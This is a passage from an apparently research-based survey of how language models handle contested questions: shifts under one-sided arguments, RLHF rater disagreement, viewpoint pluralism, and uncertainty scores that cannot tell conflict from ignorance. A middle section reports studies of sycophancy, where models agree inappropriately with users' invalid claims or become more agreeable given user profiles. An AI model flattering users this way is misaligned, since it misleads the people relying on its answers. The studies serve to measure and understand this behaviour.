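Other positions changed easily. Claude 3.5 Haiku's answers were evenly split on whether to take down historic statues. Given only arguments for removal, it supported removal every time, and given only arguments against, it opposed removal 97.2% of the time. Llama 3.1 405B always gave a negative view of the Affordable Care Act, the US health insurance law, when given only arguments against it. Adding one argument in favour reduced the share of negative answers to 6.7%. On some issues, the arguments had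 the opposite effect. Llama 3.1 8B became 12.2 percentage points more favourable to a TikTok ban when given only arguments against it.

Claude Opus 4 declined to take a side on gun control in 83.3% of trials when the prompt contained no arguments, but it stopped refusing when the prompt included arguments, even balanced ones. Balanced arguments don't settle the issue, so the original refusals can't have been based only on a judgement that it has no settled answer.

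Triedman and Shmatikov don't say how far a model should move, since there is no correct position to move towards. Some of the shifts are still suspiciously large. Haiku's even split on statues looks like a balance between well-known arguments. The arguments it was shown came from a public website, so it had probably seen them or similar ones in training, and a position that rests on a lot of evidence should barely change when someone repeats part of it. Haiku's complete reversals are closer to what one would expect from ignorance.

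Haiku may have read the prompt as a request to judge only the supplied arguments, in which case it was reasonable to agree with the only side presented. But a user who asks a search assistant about statues wants to know about the issue itself, and may not realise that the answer depends on which side's pages the search happened to find.

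## People who judge the same answer differently

Developers train language models partly on people's judgements of the models' answers, and people often disagree about which answer is better. The usual method reduces these judgements to one score per answer. A conflict between raters can then look the same as a weak preference they all share.

### From votes to a score

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers use these choices to train a second program, the reward model, to score answers. They then train the language model to produce answers that score highly.

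Most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry formula, which converts the gap between two scores, r_A and r_B, into the probability that a rater chooses answer A over answer B:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% probability of being chosen. If a share p of raters choose answer A, the score gap that best fits their choices is ln(p / (1 − p)).

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two answers, one of 53 words and one of 356, to a question about whether a gold or a silver necklace is a better gift. Suppose that 60% of raters choose the short answer. The log-odds gap between the answers is then ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, but very different groups of raters could have produced it. Every rater might have a weak preference for the short answer and choose it 60% of the time. Or the raters might be in conflict,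 with 60% sure that the short answer is better and 40% just as sure of the long one. Or 20% might be sure of the short answer while the rest choose at random because they don't care.

| Raters | Choose the short answer | Change their choice when asked again | Say "no preference" if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All lean slightly towards the short answer | 60% | 48% | 0% |
| 60% sure of the short answer, 40% sure of the long one | 60% | 0% | 0% |
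| 20% sure of the short answer, 80% indifferent | 60% | 40% | 80% |

The score gap is 0.41 in both rows, but always giving the short answer would suit everyone in the first row fairly well and disappoint 40% of the people in the second.

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that no analysis of anonymous choices between two answers can tell such groups apart, however many choices there are. Changing the survey can help distinguish them. One change is to ask some raters the same question twice. Two different raters disagree 48% of the time in every row, so if raters disagree with themselves less often than that, some of the disagreement between raters is lasting. Another change is to offer a "no preference" option, which reveals indifference.

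Saravanan and colleagues tested this only on simulated raters. Real raters may remember their first choice and repeat it, which would make a weak preference look firm. The indifferent raters in the third row are plausible, since *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some ratings reflect no underlying preference.

### Hidden context

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input. The rater's identity is usually hidden, and so are the rater's instructions if developers combine datasets. Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, for example, combines choices about which answer is more helpful with choices about which is less harmful.

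Their main example is a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Its users say whether they want information about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users have high incomes and find the information slightly annoying (a value of −1), while 20% have low incomes and find it very useful (a value of 10). The information's average value is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, but 80% of users vote against it. An answer that includes it therefore scores about 1.39 lower than one that doesn't, and training teaches the chatbot to leave it out.

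When there are more than two answers, Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the reward model ranks them by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by the average probability that a rater prefers it to another answer. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can favour a mediocre answer. In its hypothetical example, a third of raters value a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. Another third swap the values for long and short. The rest value a medium summary at 1 and the others at 0.

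Long and short summaries each have an average value of 1.33, and medium ones average 1. But medium ranks first if raters always choose the summary they value more, because two thirds of them prefer medium to long and two thirds prefer medium to short. Medium still ranks first under the noisier choices that Shirali and colleagues assume, but raters choose it in only 50.3% of its comparisons.

The average may not be the right goal either. It helps the low-income students, but Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge that it could also give a few people with extreme preferences too much influence. They also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone, since a comparison doesn't record how strongly the rater feels.

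Their alternative, distributional preference learning, gives each answer a range of possible scores. One version describes the range by a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. The probability that a rater chooses A is then

Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Another version assigns probabilities to a fixed list of scores.

To test whether the method could detect hidden context, the researchers measured how much of the variation in scores came from the answers themselves. With the first version, the share was 0.89 for the helpfulness choices in HH-RLHF, 0.77 for the harmlessness choices and 0.53 for both together. The lower combined share showed that the method had detected the influence of something missing from the text.

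The ranges also helped with prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined choices preferred the harmful answer to a safe one in 25.1% of cases. The version with a fixed list of scores did so in 32.1% of cases at first, but in only 13.4% when the researchers compared scores near the bottom of each range. A helpful but harmful answer scores low there because some raters would reject it.

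However, a wide range of scores does not necessarily indicate a conflict. Siththaranjan and colleagues also count a rater's own inconsistency as hidden context. The three groups judging the necklace answers would produce the same votes, and therefore the same ranges.

### What raters disagree about

Zhang and colleagues examined two datasets in which several raters compared each pair of answers. Excluding pairs with only ties or slight preferences, raters disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers then read samples of these pairs and identified ten causes of disagreement, often finding more than one in the same pair.

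Length was the most common cause, contributing to 38% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. About a fifth involved a vague prompt. For example, one prompt told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, a type of database program. One answer described the server, and the other responded as the server would. Errors in the answers contributed to 14% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

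These causes need different remedies. If the prompt is vague, the user could supply the missing context. A preference for short answers is a matter of taste. If one rater missed an error that another noticed, the disagreement comes partly from ignorance, and checking the answer would settle it. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences rather than mistakes. The samples were small and the researchers agreed only moderately about the causes (Cohen's kappa of 0.59 and 0.58), but length and format appear often enough among the causes that the conclusion is credible.

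The reward models' scores hardly reflected the disagreement. One model was trained to predict the raters' combined helpfulness scores, from 1 to 5. Its scores for two answers differed by an average of 1.57 points when raters agreed on the better one, 1.34 when raters strongly favoured opposite answers, and 0.86 even when most raters called the answers equal. A small gap was therefore a poor sign of disagreement. Ranking pairs by how small their gap was placed a strongly disputed pair above an undisputed one only 40% to 49% of the time, depending on the model, when guessing would give 50%.

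The researchers' own distributional models succeeded 58% to 65% of the time, and they predicted which answer people preferred about as accurately as ordinary ones. They learned from every rater's vote, including ties and the difference between slight and strong preferences. The improvement is real, but a detector that gets at least a third of these comparisons wrong can't reliably show where people disagree.

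Developers also use language models to judge other models' answers. The judge in this study picked a winner about as often when raters disagreed (73.8% of MultiPref pairs) as when they agreed (73.1%). For vague prompts, it scored answers that covered several interpretations higher than answers that asked the user to clarify, with averages of 8.48 and 6.94 out of 10.

### Newer ways to represent a split

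Researchers have since tried to make the score ranges more informative. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same number leaves the predicted choices unchanged. Comparisons alone therefore can't show how wide the ranges are in absolute terms.

They solve this by adding two labels for each answer, which record whether its quality exceeds a low threshold and a high one. If the thresholds are 0 and 1, and 84% of judgements place an answer above the first and 16% above the second, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.5. If the shares are 60% and 40%, the mean is the same but the standard deviation is about 2, so opinions of the answer vary much more.

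This improved the reward models' performance on four datasets. But the labels came from other reward models and from language models acting as judges. Such systems can favor one answer just as strongly when people disagree as when they agree, so it is unclear how much human disagreement the new ranges capture.

A bell curve also has only one peak, so it can't represent the two peaks that opposed groups of raters produce. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reports that repeated ratings of the same answer often form clusters or opposite camps. Its reward model can produce distributions with several peaks, and it did so more often for examples where raters disagreed more.

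*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) proposes a set of reward functions whose preferences split in the same proportions as the raters'. Five functions would be enough for the necklace answers, with three favouring the short answer. This preserves the 60/40 split, but it would represent a group of nearly undecided raters as two opposed camps.

Recording who made each choice avoids that mistake. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) describes a method that infers a new person's scores from a few of their earlier choices. Someone who consistently picks short answers would then look different from someone with no consistent preference.

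None of these methods can recover a preference that the raters had no chance to express. If both necklace answers had 350 words, for example, the votes couldn't show whether any rater preferred short answers. According to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), several popular training methods have trouble learning varied preferences because the answers in existing datasets are too alike.

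### How many viewpoints an answer represents

Overton pluralism is the extent to which an answer to a contested question includes all the reasonable views. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions acceptable in public debate.

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, measured how well models' answers represent people with different views, using 60 questions and 1,208 participants in the US. Each participant wrote their opinion on three of the questions, voted on other people's opinions, and rated how well eight models' answers represented their own view. The researchers grouped people who voted alike and counted a group's view as represented if its members gave the answer an average rating of at least 4 out of 5.

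A model's score is the average share of views that its answers represent. Participants held six views on gun control, for example. An answer that represented only two of these, support for stricter laws (held by about 61% of participants) and a mixed position (about 5%), would score 2/6, or 0.33. If each view were weighted by the share of participants who held it, the answer would score 0.66.

The eight models scored 0.39 on average, compared with about 0.17 for representing exactly one view per question. Even the best answers from all eight models combined would score only 0.69. The average weighted score was 0.48, slightly below the 0.52 a model would get by satisfying only the largest group each time. The models included GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so current models may do better.

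Representing many views is different from seeming neutral. A bland centrist answer may strike both sides as fair while leaving out most of what people think. Models that scored higher in this study tended to seem more politically slanted in an earlier one (a correlation of −0.41), but a comparison of seven models is weak evidence of a general pattern.

A high coverage score also doesn't guarantee a good answer. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends also measuring validity, the share of the views in an answer that people support. An answer that listed all six views on gun control and four that nobody holds would have full coverage but a validity of 0.6. This is a realistic risk because *PERSPECTRA* (2026) found that models overestimate the number of distinct viewpoints in a debate.

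Listing views doesn't show how common they are, either. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) examined survey questions from many countries. In 56.8% of question-country pairs, no answer had more than 60% support. When asked directly, a model still put too much probability on one answer. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) found that some models cover nearly the full range of perspectives but give too little space to the rarer ones.

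### Adapting to users and flattering them

A model that knows something about a user can use that knowledge to choose a frame for its answer, or to tell the user what they want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) defines sycophancy as inappropriate agreement, since there is nothing wrong with agreeing with a correct claim or respecting a genuine preference.

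The difference between selecting a frame and flattery is clear in some cases. Suppose a patient says that she lives in country B and that antibiotics will cure her cold. Following country B's guideline selects a frame, because the right guideline depends on where she lives. Agreeing about the antibiotics is flattery, because antibiotics don't work on the viruses that cause colds. Moving to country A would change which guideline applies, but changing her mind about antibiotics wouldn't change the correct answer.

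Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that raters have only a weak tendency to reward agreement, which could teach models this kind of flattery. In HH-RLHF, the chosen answer was more agreeable than the rejected one in 35.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9%, a difference of 10.6 percentage points. Much of this preference was for agreement with valid claims. But when users made invalid claims about morality or relationships, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers, and −2.3 points in Community Alignment, a dataset designed to capture diverse values. The effect therefore depends on who the raters are and what developers ask them to judge.

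Information about the user had a clearer effect. Across 14 models, placing a matching user profile directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. Conversations with a different person also raised inappropriate agreement, although they contain no information about the right frame for the current user, so at least part of the increase is not useful adaptation.

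*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) studied two weeks of real conversations from 38 people. Profiles summarising what a chatbot had learned about its user made Gemini 2.5 Pro's personal advice 45% more agreeable, but had no significant effect on the newer GPT-5.1.

Adapting to a user's frame is much harder to distinguish from telling him what he wants to hear when the frame includes his values. Suppose a farmer in the Guadiana basin tells a model that farming matters more than the wetland, then asks whether the government should transfer water to another province. An answer based on his values does both. Checking whether the answer would change if he changed his mind doesn't help here, because someone with different values could reasonably receive a different recommendation. The figures for how much water farmers pump should be the same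 for everyone, but which facts the answer emphasises may differ.

Jain and colleagues accept that deciding when a model reflects a user's viewpoint too much is a normative judgement. Participants in their study rated how far the model's political explanations reflected their own views. The ratings rose by about 0.25 to 0.5 points on a four-point scale when the model had inferred those views accurately. Either adaptation or flattery would produce this increase.

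A pattern across many answers can be better evidence of sycophancy than a single answer. *OP-Bench* (2026) considers an assistant sycophantic if it consistently takes the user's side in moral dilemmas, whatever the circumstances. This is a reasonable test because people sometimes act against their own values, so a model that faithfully applied a user's values would sometimes disagree with the user.

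Another warning sign is a narrower range of views. In *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026) found that models' answers to subjective questions covered fewer perspectives after the user revealed a belief. A narrower answer would suit the farmer if he wanted help arguing for his position at a public meeting, but if he was still deciding what to think about the transfer, it would leave out the arguments he most needed to hear.

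## Whether uncertainty scores can tell conflict from ignorance

A user who knew that a model's answer was uncertain because of ignorance could look for a source, and one who knew that the cause was conflicting knowledge could compare the sources already at hand. Most uncertainty scores don't distinguish these causes, and there is a short argument for thinking that many of them can't.

1. Entropy, semantic entropy and sample agreement depend only on how often a model gives each answer when it answers the same question many times.
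2. Conflict and ignorance can produce the same frequencies.
3. Therefore, these scores can't reliably separate conflict from ignorance.

The first premise follows from the formulas. Sample agreement, for example, is the chance that two samples match, which is the sum of the squared probabilities. For an even split between two answers, it is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, whatever caused the split. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering* (2026) argues more broadly that most current methods measure how consistent a model's answers are with each other, so they miss answers that are consistent but wrong.

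One example is enough to establish the second premise. If a model gives each of the two published dates for Nixon's retirement half the time, its answers are distributed the same way as those of a model that splits evenly between two guesses at an obscure birthday.

The two states could still differ on average, which is why the conclusion includes the word "reliably". Suppose that disputed facts lead to an even two-way split 60% of the time and unknown facts do so 10% of the time. If both kinds of question are equally common, six out of seven such splits come from disputes, so an even split is useful evidence of a dispute. Entropy loses some of this evidence. An even two-way split has an entropy of 1 bit, but a model that gives one date 85% of the time and six others 2.5% each also has an entropy of about 1 bit. In *DYNAMICQA*, average semantic entropy differed by only 8% at most between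 disputed facts and little-known ones.

### The proof

*The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result. It assumes that each question has a true probability distribution over answers, p\*. If the question is which hormone people with type 1 diabetes lack, insulin has a probability of 1 because it is the only correct answer. The question of which medication to take for type 2 diabetes has several correct answers, some likelier than others.

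They measure a model's error by how far its own distribution, p, is from the true one:

KL(p\*‖p) = Σ p\* log₂(p\*/p).

This is zero when the two distributions match. Tomov and colleagues call it epistemic uncertainty and call the entropy of p\* aleatoric uncertainty. The proof has four steps.

1. Take any distribution p that a model might give over K answers.
2. The true distribution could be identical to p, in which case the error is zero.
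3. Or the only right answer could be the one the model considers least likely. The error is then −log₂ of that answer's probability. The smallest of K probabilities can't exceed 1/K, so the error is at least log₂ K.
4. Any score calculated from p alone is the same in both cases, so it can't show whether the error is zero or large.

For an even split between two answers, the error is zero if both are equally valid and 1 bit if only one is right.

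The proof is about whether a model's distribution is correct, but its last step also applies to conflicting evidence. If one model has learned two contradictory dates and another has learned none, but both end up with the same p, every score calculated from p is the same for both.

Tomov and colleagues needed a separate argument for scores based on disagreement between models, because a group of models provides several distributions instead of one. If three models each assign probability 1 to a different answer, their disagreement reaches its maximum of about 1.58 bits. Yet if all three answers are equally valid, the average of the models' forecasts is exactly right.

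### Why the scores still detect errors

These results seem to contradict the many experiments in which semantic entropy and similar scores predicted mistakes. Tomov and colleagues attribute the difference to the choice of questions. Most earlier tests used questions with one right answer, for which the error is −log₂ of the probability the model assigns to that answer.

High entropy guarantees a substantial error in this case, because if no answer has a high probability, the right answer doesn't either. With two possible answers and an entropy of 1 bit, the right one has a probability of 0.5, so the error is 1 bit.

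Low entropy offers a weaker guarantee, because a model can be confident in a wrong answer. But a model whose average error is small can't often be confidently wrong. Suppose its average error is 0.5 bits, and its entropy is at most 0.47 bits on 80% of questions, so that it gives one answer to each of them a probability of at least 0.9. Each time that answer is wrong, the error is at least −log₂ 0.1, or 3.32 bits. By their formula, the favoured answer is right on at least 1 − 0.5/(3.32 × 0.8), or about 81%, of these questions.

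Nixon's retirement date and the obscure birthday each have one right answer, so high entropy on either question is a valid sign that the model may be wrong. But it doesn't show whether the cause is conflicting knowledge or ignorance.

### Questions with known answer distributions

To test the theory, Tomov and colleagues needed questions with several answers and an estimate of how likely each answer was. They took questions from the MAQA and AmbigQA datasets and counted the passages in English Wikipedia that supported each answer. They used a language model to check that each passage stated the fact. For a question asking for one component of the fire triangle, they found 31 passages for heat, 32 for fuel and 25 for oxygen, which gave probabilities of 0.35, 0.36 and 0.29. The final sets have 468 questions from MAQA and 2,553 from AmbigQA.

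They tested two versions each of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 14B. The table shows how often a score correctly ranked two questions by the size of the model's error, and chance is 0.5. TriviaQA has one right answer per question. The ranges cover the different models, except in the last row, where they cover the two groups of three models.

| Score | TriviaQA | MAQA questions | AmbigQA questions |
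|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Small network reading the model's internal activity | 0.69–0.80 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.61–0.62 |
| Disagreement among three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |

The proof does not rule out success in the second row, because a model's internal activity could contain information that its answers don't. The small networks did slightly better than semantic entropy on most of the MAQA questions, but not by enough to be useful. On the questions with the most evenly spread answers, many scores ranked errors worse than chance, because a model with low entropy must have the wrong distribution when the right one is wide.

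However, the measure of error is open to question. One item asks for the name of a princess in the film *Frozen*, and the Wikipedia counts give Elsa a probability of 0.67 and Anna 0.33. A model that answers "Elsa" 99% of the time and "Anna" 1% of the time is always right. Yet its error by this measure is about 1.29 bits, higher than the 1 bit for a model that is wrong half the time on a question with one right answer. Part of the collapse in the table may therefore come from scoring models on how closely they match Wikipedia's proportions, which few users care about.

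Tomov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown that models approach these proportions as training data grows. But they found that two other large text collections gave similar proportions, and that their results held when they randomly altered the proportions.

### Asking for every answer at once

An earlier study of MAQA reached a more hopeful conclusion. Yang and colleagues wrote its 2,042 questions, each of which requires a complete list of answers, such as all the judges in the first season of *Britain's Got Talent*. The questions cover general knowledge, mathematics and commonsense reasoning. The researchers tested whether five uncertainty measures could predict how many of the listed answers were correct.

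The measures did worse than on questions with one answer, but they remained useful. For general knowledge, the entropy of the first token of each answer distinguished better responses from worse ones 64% of the time for Qwen1.5 7B, compared with 72% on single-answer questions. For Mistral 7B, both figures were about 69%. Consistency among five sampled responses also predicted correctness across models and tasks.

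The different format probably explains much of the disagreement with Tomov and colleagues. A model that knows all three judges can give a different name each time it is asked for one, but it can give the same list every time it is asked for all of them, so inconsistent lists are a sign that it doesn't know. Yang and colleagues also scored correctness rather than the match to a reference distribution.

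Asking for lists might also help tell conflict from ignorance. If asked repeatedly for every published date of Nixon's retirement, a model that had learned both dates could list the same two each time, while a model that was guessing might list different ones. MAQA doesn't test this, because its questions have clear, undisputed sets of answers.

### The same question in three versions

Comparisons between datasets can't rule out other differences between the questions, such as difficulty. *Why Don't You Know?* addresses this with 539 matched triplets (1,617 questions). GPT-5 rewrote questions from MAQA, and human annotators checked every version and often corrected it.

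- The single-answer version has exactly one correct answer, so a wrong answer reflects missing knowledge.
- The multi-answer version accepts any one of several answers, as in "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War."
- The ambiguous version leaves out something essential. A question about a language of the Jammu region, for example, might refer only to "that region".

The ambiguous versions were the hardest to write. Annotators edited 218 of the 592 candidates and rejected 26, because GPT-5 tended to remove either too little context or nearly all of it.

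The researchers applied 16 uncertainty methods to five models: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 2.5 14B, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1. Their main measure discards a model's most uncertain answers first and tracks the quality of those that remain. A score of 1 means the uncertainty method ranks the answers in the ideal order for discarding, and 0 means it does no better than a random order. For ambiguous questions, only a request for clarification or a refusal counted as correct.

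The table gives averages over the five models for at least one method of each type. The third column covers ambiguous and single-answer questions together.

| Method | Single answer | Several valid answers | Single answer and ambiguous | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer's wording | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 | 0.415 |
| Similarity between samples (degree matrix) | 0.555 | 0.394 | 0.372 | 0.336 |
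| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 | 0.425 |
| Semantic density | 0.644 | 0.392 | 0.427 | 0.379 |
| Stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 | 0.319 |

All 16 methods did worse on average once missing knowledge was no longer the only source of uncertainty. Semantic density, which measures how much probability the model gives to answers close in meaning to its main one, was the best method when only one answer was valid, but it lost more than a third of its score when several were. The score for stated confidence fell most, from 0.855 to 0.295 for GPT-4.1 and, for Llama 3.3 70B, from 0.764 to 0.076, which is close to random.

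The two smaller models were partial exceptions. On questions with several valid answers, 4 of the 16 methods did slightly better for Llama 3.1 8B, and 7 did for Qwen 2.5 14B. The researchers suggest that these models may know only one of the valid answers and repeat it, while larger models know several and alternate between them, which makes them look less certain.

The researchers found the same general pattern in two newer models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6, which don't reveal token probabilities. All five methods they tested did worse once they added another source of uncertainty. When questions had several valid answers, counting the different meanings among GPT-5.6's samples scored −0.029, slightly worse than discarding answers at random.

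### Why scores rise with valid answers and fall with ambiguity

The loss of accuracy has opposite causes in the two cases. Suppose that a question has N equally good answers and a model knows all of them. If it gives each one a probability of 1/N, the uncertainty of any answer, measured by its probability, is

−log₂(1/N) = log₂ N.

If all valid answers are equally likely, entropy is zero with one answer, 1 bit with two, and about 3.6 bits with twelve. A model that could name any of a dozen desert animals would therefore look much more uncertain than a model choosing between two guesses at a birthday. Measures of agreement between samples have the same problem, because twelve correct animals look like twelve conflicting answers.

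Subtracting log₂ N would correct the score if someone knew N, the number of valid answers, and how evenly the model should choose between them, but nobody knows this for most questions.

Ambiguous wording tends to make scores too low. When asked for Georgia's capital, a model that always takes "Georgia" to mean the country will answer "Tbilisi" every time, with an entropy of zero, even if the user means the US state. In the triplet experiment, uncertainty was lower for ambiguous questions that models answered than for questions they got wrong. Input clarification ensembling is meant to expose such assumptions, but it works only if it finds the other meanings.

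The models asked for clarification in at most 3.5% of cases, and three of them never did. The prompt may be partly responsible, since its instructions to reply in one sentence and "provide only the answer" discourage questions. The low rate is therefore weak evidence about how these models would respond in an ordinary conversation. But the prompt doesn't explain why their uncertainty scores stayed low.

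None of the triplets contains contradictory evidence, so the results show that scores respond badly to harmless variety and to missing context, but not how they respond to a disputed fact. If a model alternates between Nixon's two dates, its score could rise, as it does with several valid answers. If it has settled on one date and never mentions the other, the score could stay low, as it does with ambiguous wording. Models tend to pick one of two conflicting documents without telling the user, which suggests that the second outcome is common.

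### Predicting answers in pairs

A method can avoid the impossibility argument by using more than the distribution of single answers. *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) trains a model to predict two answers to the same question, with access to the first when it predicts the second. Copying from the first answer improves the second prediction only if the model hasn't already learned the process that produces the answers, so the amount it copies shows how much it hadn't learned.

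In both of the following cases, each of two dates has a probability of 50%. In the first, web pages about Nixon's retirement are split evenly between two dates, the model knows this, and someone picks two pages independently. In the second, the model knows that a person's birthday is either 3 July or 15 June, and someone finds two accurate reports of it.

| Pair of reports | Pages split evenly between two dates | Accurate reports of an unknown birthday |
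|---|---|---|
| Both give the first date | 25% | 50% |
| First date, then second date | 25% | 0% |
| Second date, then first date | 25% | 0% |
| Both give the second date | 25% | 50% |
| Information the reports share | 0 bits | 1 bit |

The last row is the mutual information, I(Y₁;Y₂) = H(Y₁) + H(Y₂) − H(Y₁,Y₂). Each report has an entropy of 1 bit in both cases. The four equally likely pairs in the first case have an entropy of 2 bits, so the mutual information is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 bits. The two equally likely pairs in the second case have an entropy of 1 bit, so the mutual information is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit.

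Keynes's urns differ in the same way. Two draws from the urn with known proportions share no information, while two from the other urn share about 0.08 bits if every proportion is equally likely at the start, because the first ball is evidence about the urn's contents.

Johnson and colleagues prove that copying when it helps, and only then, is equivalent to a stronger form of calibration, in which a model correctly estimates how far its own probabilities may be from the true ones. Their experiments covered ambiguous images, an artificial language task and navigation with limited information. These tasks are much simpler than answering open questions with a large language model.

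The method has two limitations as a test for conflict. First, training needs pairs of independent answers, but web pages often copy each other. If every pair came from pages with a common source, the two dates would always match, and a dispute would look like ignorance. Second, answers can share no information without conflicting, as when two people each name a desert animal at random from a list the model knows. Pair prediction can show that a wide spread of answers doesn't come from ignorance, but someone still has to judge whether the answers contradict each other.

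### Repeating an answer in the prompt

*To Believe or Not to Believe Your LLM* (Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2024) approximates pairs without any new training, using a method called iterative prompting.

1. The model answers the question.
2. A new prompt presents that answer as one possible answer and asks the same question again.
3. The probabilities of the first and second answers together form a distribution over pairs, from which the method calculates the shared information.

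A model that has learned the answer should give it even if the prompt suggests a different one. If the model is guessing, it should tend to repeat the suggestion, because it has no basis for preferring its own guess. This idea resembles the test proposed earlier, which treats a wide spread of answers as a sign of conflict if one document barely changes the spread.

The method's weakness is that it assumes a knowledgeable model ignores the suggestion. Tomov and colleagues call this unrealistic because research on knowledge conflicts shows that models often adopt whatever the prompt states. Suppose a model has learned both of Nixon's dates equally well but repeats the suggested one 80% of the time. The shared information is then about 0.28 bits, when it should be zero. The method could still work if models copied even more when they don't know the answer, since a model that always repeated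 a suggested birthday would score 1 bit.

In practice the advantage seems small. Tomov and colleagues found that iterative prompting ranked errors correctly 69% to 90% of the time on TriviaQA, 53% to 60% on the MAQA questions and 56% to 66% on the AmbigQA questions. Semantic entropy had almost the same figures, even though iterative prompting was designed for questions with several answers. The objection about Wikipedia's proportions applies here too, and the test included no disputed facts, so it doesn't rule out that iterative prompting could help detect conflict.

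### Reading the reasons behind the answers

Entropy ignores the explanations that sampled responses often contain alongside their answers. Nan, He and colleagues (2025) use these explanations in *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* They collected ten responses to each question from Llama 3 8B or GPT-3.5 and kept the questions whose responses had high entropy. They then used a second model, o1-mini, to classify the cause of the uncertainty as an ambiguous question, a gap in knowledge or both, based on the responses. The prompt attributed the responses to a fictional person called Tom, because earlier work suggested that models judge answers from others more reliably than their own.

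Some responses to a question about who was prime minister of Canada in 1920 named Arthur Meighen and mentioned that he took office in July. Others named Robert Borden and mentioned that he served until July. Counting the names would show only that the responses disagreed, but the explanations show that each answer is right for part of the year.

As a check, Nan and colleagues clarified the questions and sampled new answers. They report that uncertainty fell sharply for questions that o1-mini had labelled ambiguous, but hardly changed for those where it had attributed the uncertainty to missing knowledge. This is good evidence that the explanations contain information about the cause of the uncertainty, at least for ambiguous questions.

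This scheme has no separate category for conflicting evidence, which matters in one of its examples. When asked about the energy changes in a flashlight, a model said five times that the battery starts with electrical energy and five times, correctly, that it starts with chemical energy. The diagnosis was that some responses lacked the knowledge that batteries store chemical energy, but half of the responses stated that fact. The model seems to have had both the right belief and a competing wrong one, which is closer to conflict than to ignorance.

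The first step also removes conflicts that don't show up as differences between the model's responses. If the model gives the same date for Nixon's retirement in all ten responses, the entropy is zero and the responses are never passed to the second model. An explanation may also justify an answer the model has already chosen, so it isn't a direct record of where the answer came from.

UA-Bench (2026) requires each of 18 models to name the source of its own uncertainty, without using a second model. The impossibility argument doesn't apply to these reports because they aren't calculated from the distribution of answers, but they can still be wrong. In the experiments on shared names and contradictory tax problems, models sometimes reported missing information when the evidence conflicted.

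### Conflict between memory and passages

A more direct approach measures the evidence instead of the answers. *ERA* (Shin, Cha and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to conflicts between a model's memory and retrieved passages. It sorts questions into four categories, based on whether the model usually answers correctly from memory and whether the passages contain the answer. It then adds two small components to the model. One takes only the question as input, and the other takes the question and the passages. Each outputs a degree of belief in each category and leaves some belief unassigned.

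The conflict score groups these beliefs into "supported" (S), meaning that the passages contain the answer, and "unsupported" (U):

κ = m_memory(S) × m_passages(U) + m_memory(U) × m_passages(S).

Training gives more weight to questions with a high conflict score, unless the component that reads the passages is too uncertain. The aim is for the model to answer when either source has the answer and to output "I don't know" when neither does.

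ERA improved this balance compared with Divide-Then-Align, an earlier training method. The main measure, which combines the quality of a model's answers with the quality of its decisions not to answer, rose from 0.465 to 0.545 for Qwen3 8B and from 0.524 to 0.604 for Llama 3.1 8B. With ERA, the Qwen model declined to answer fewer of the unanswerable questions (41% compared with 48%), but a larger share of its refusals were justified (72% compared with 57%).

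However, κ does not measure conflict between answers. Suppose a model remembers one date for Nixon's retirement and a passage gives a different one. If both components assign 0.9 to "supported" and leave 0.1 uncommitted, κ is zero, even though the dates conflict. Now suppose the first component assigns 0.9 to "supported" and the second assigns 0.9 to "unsupported" because the passages are about something else. Then κ is 0.81, even though no passage contradicts anything the model remembers.

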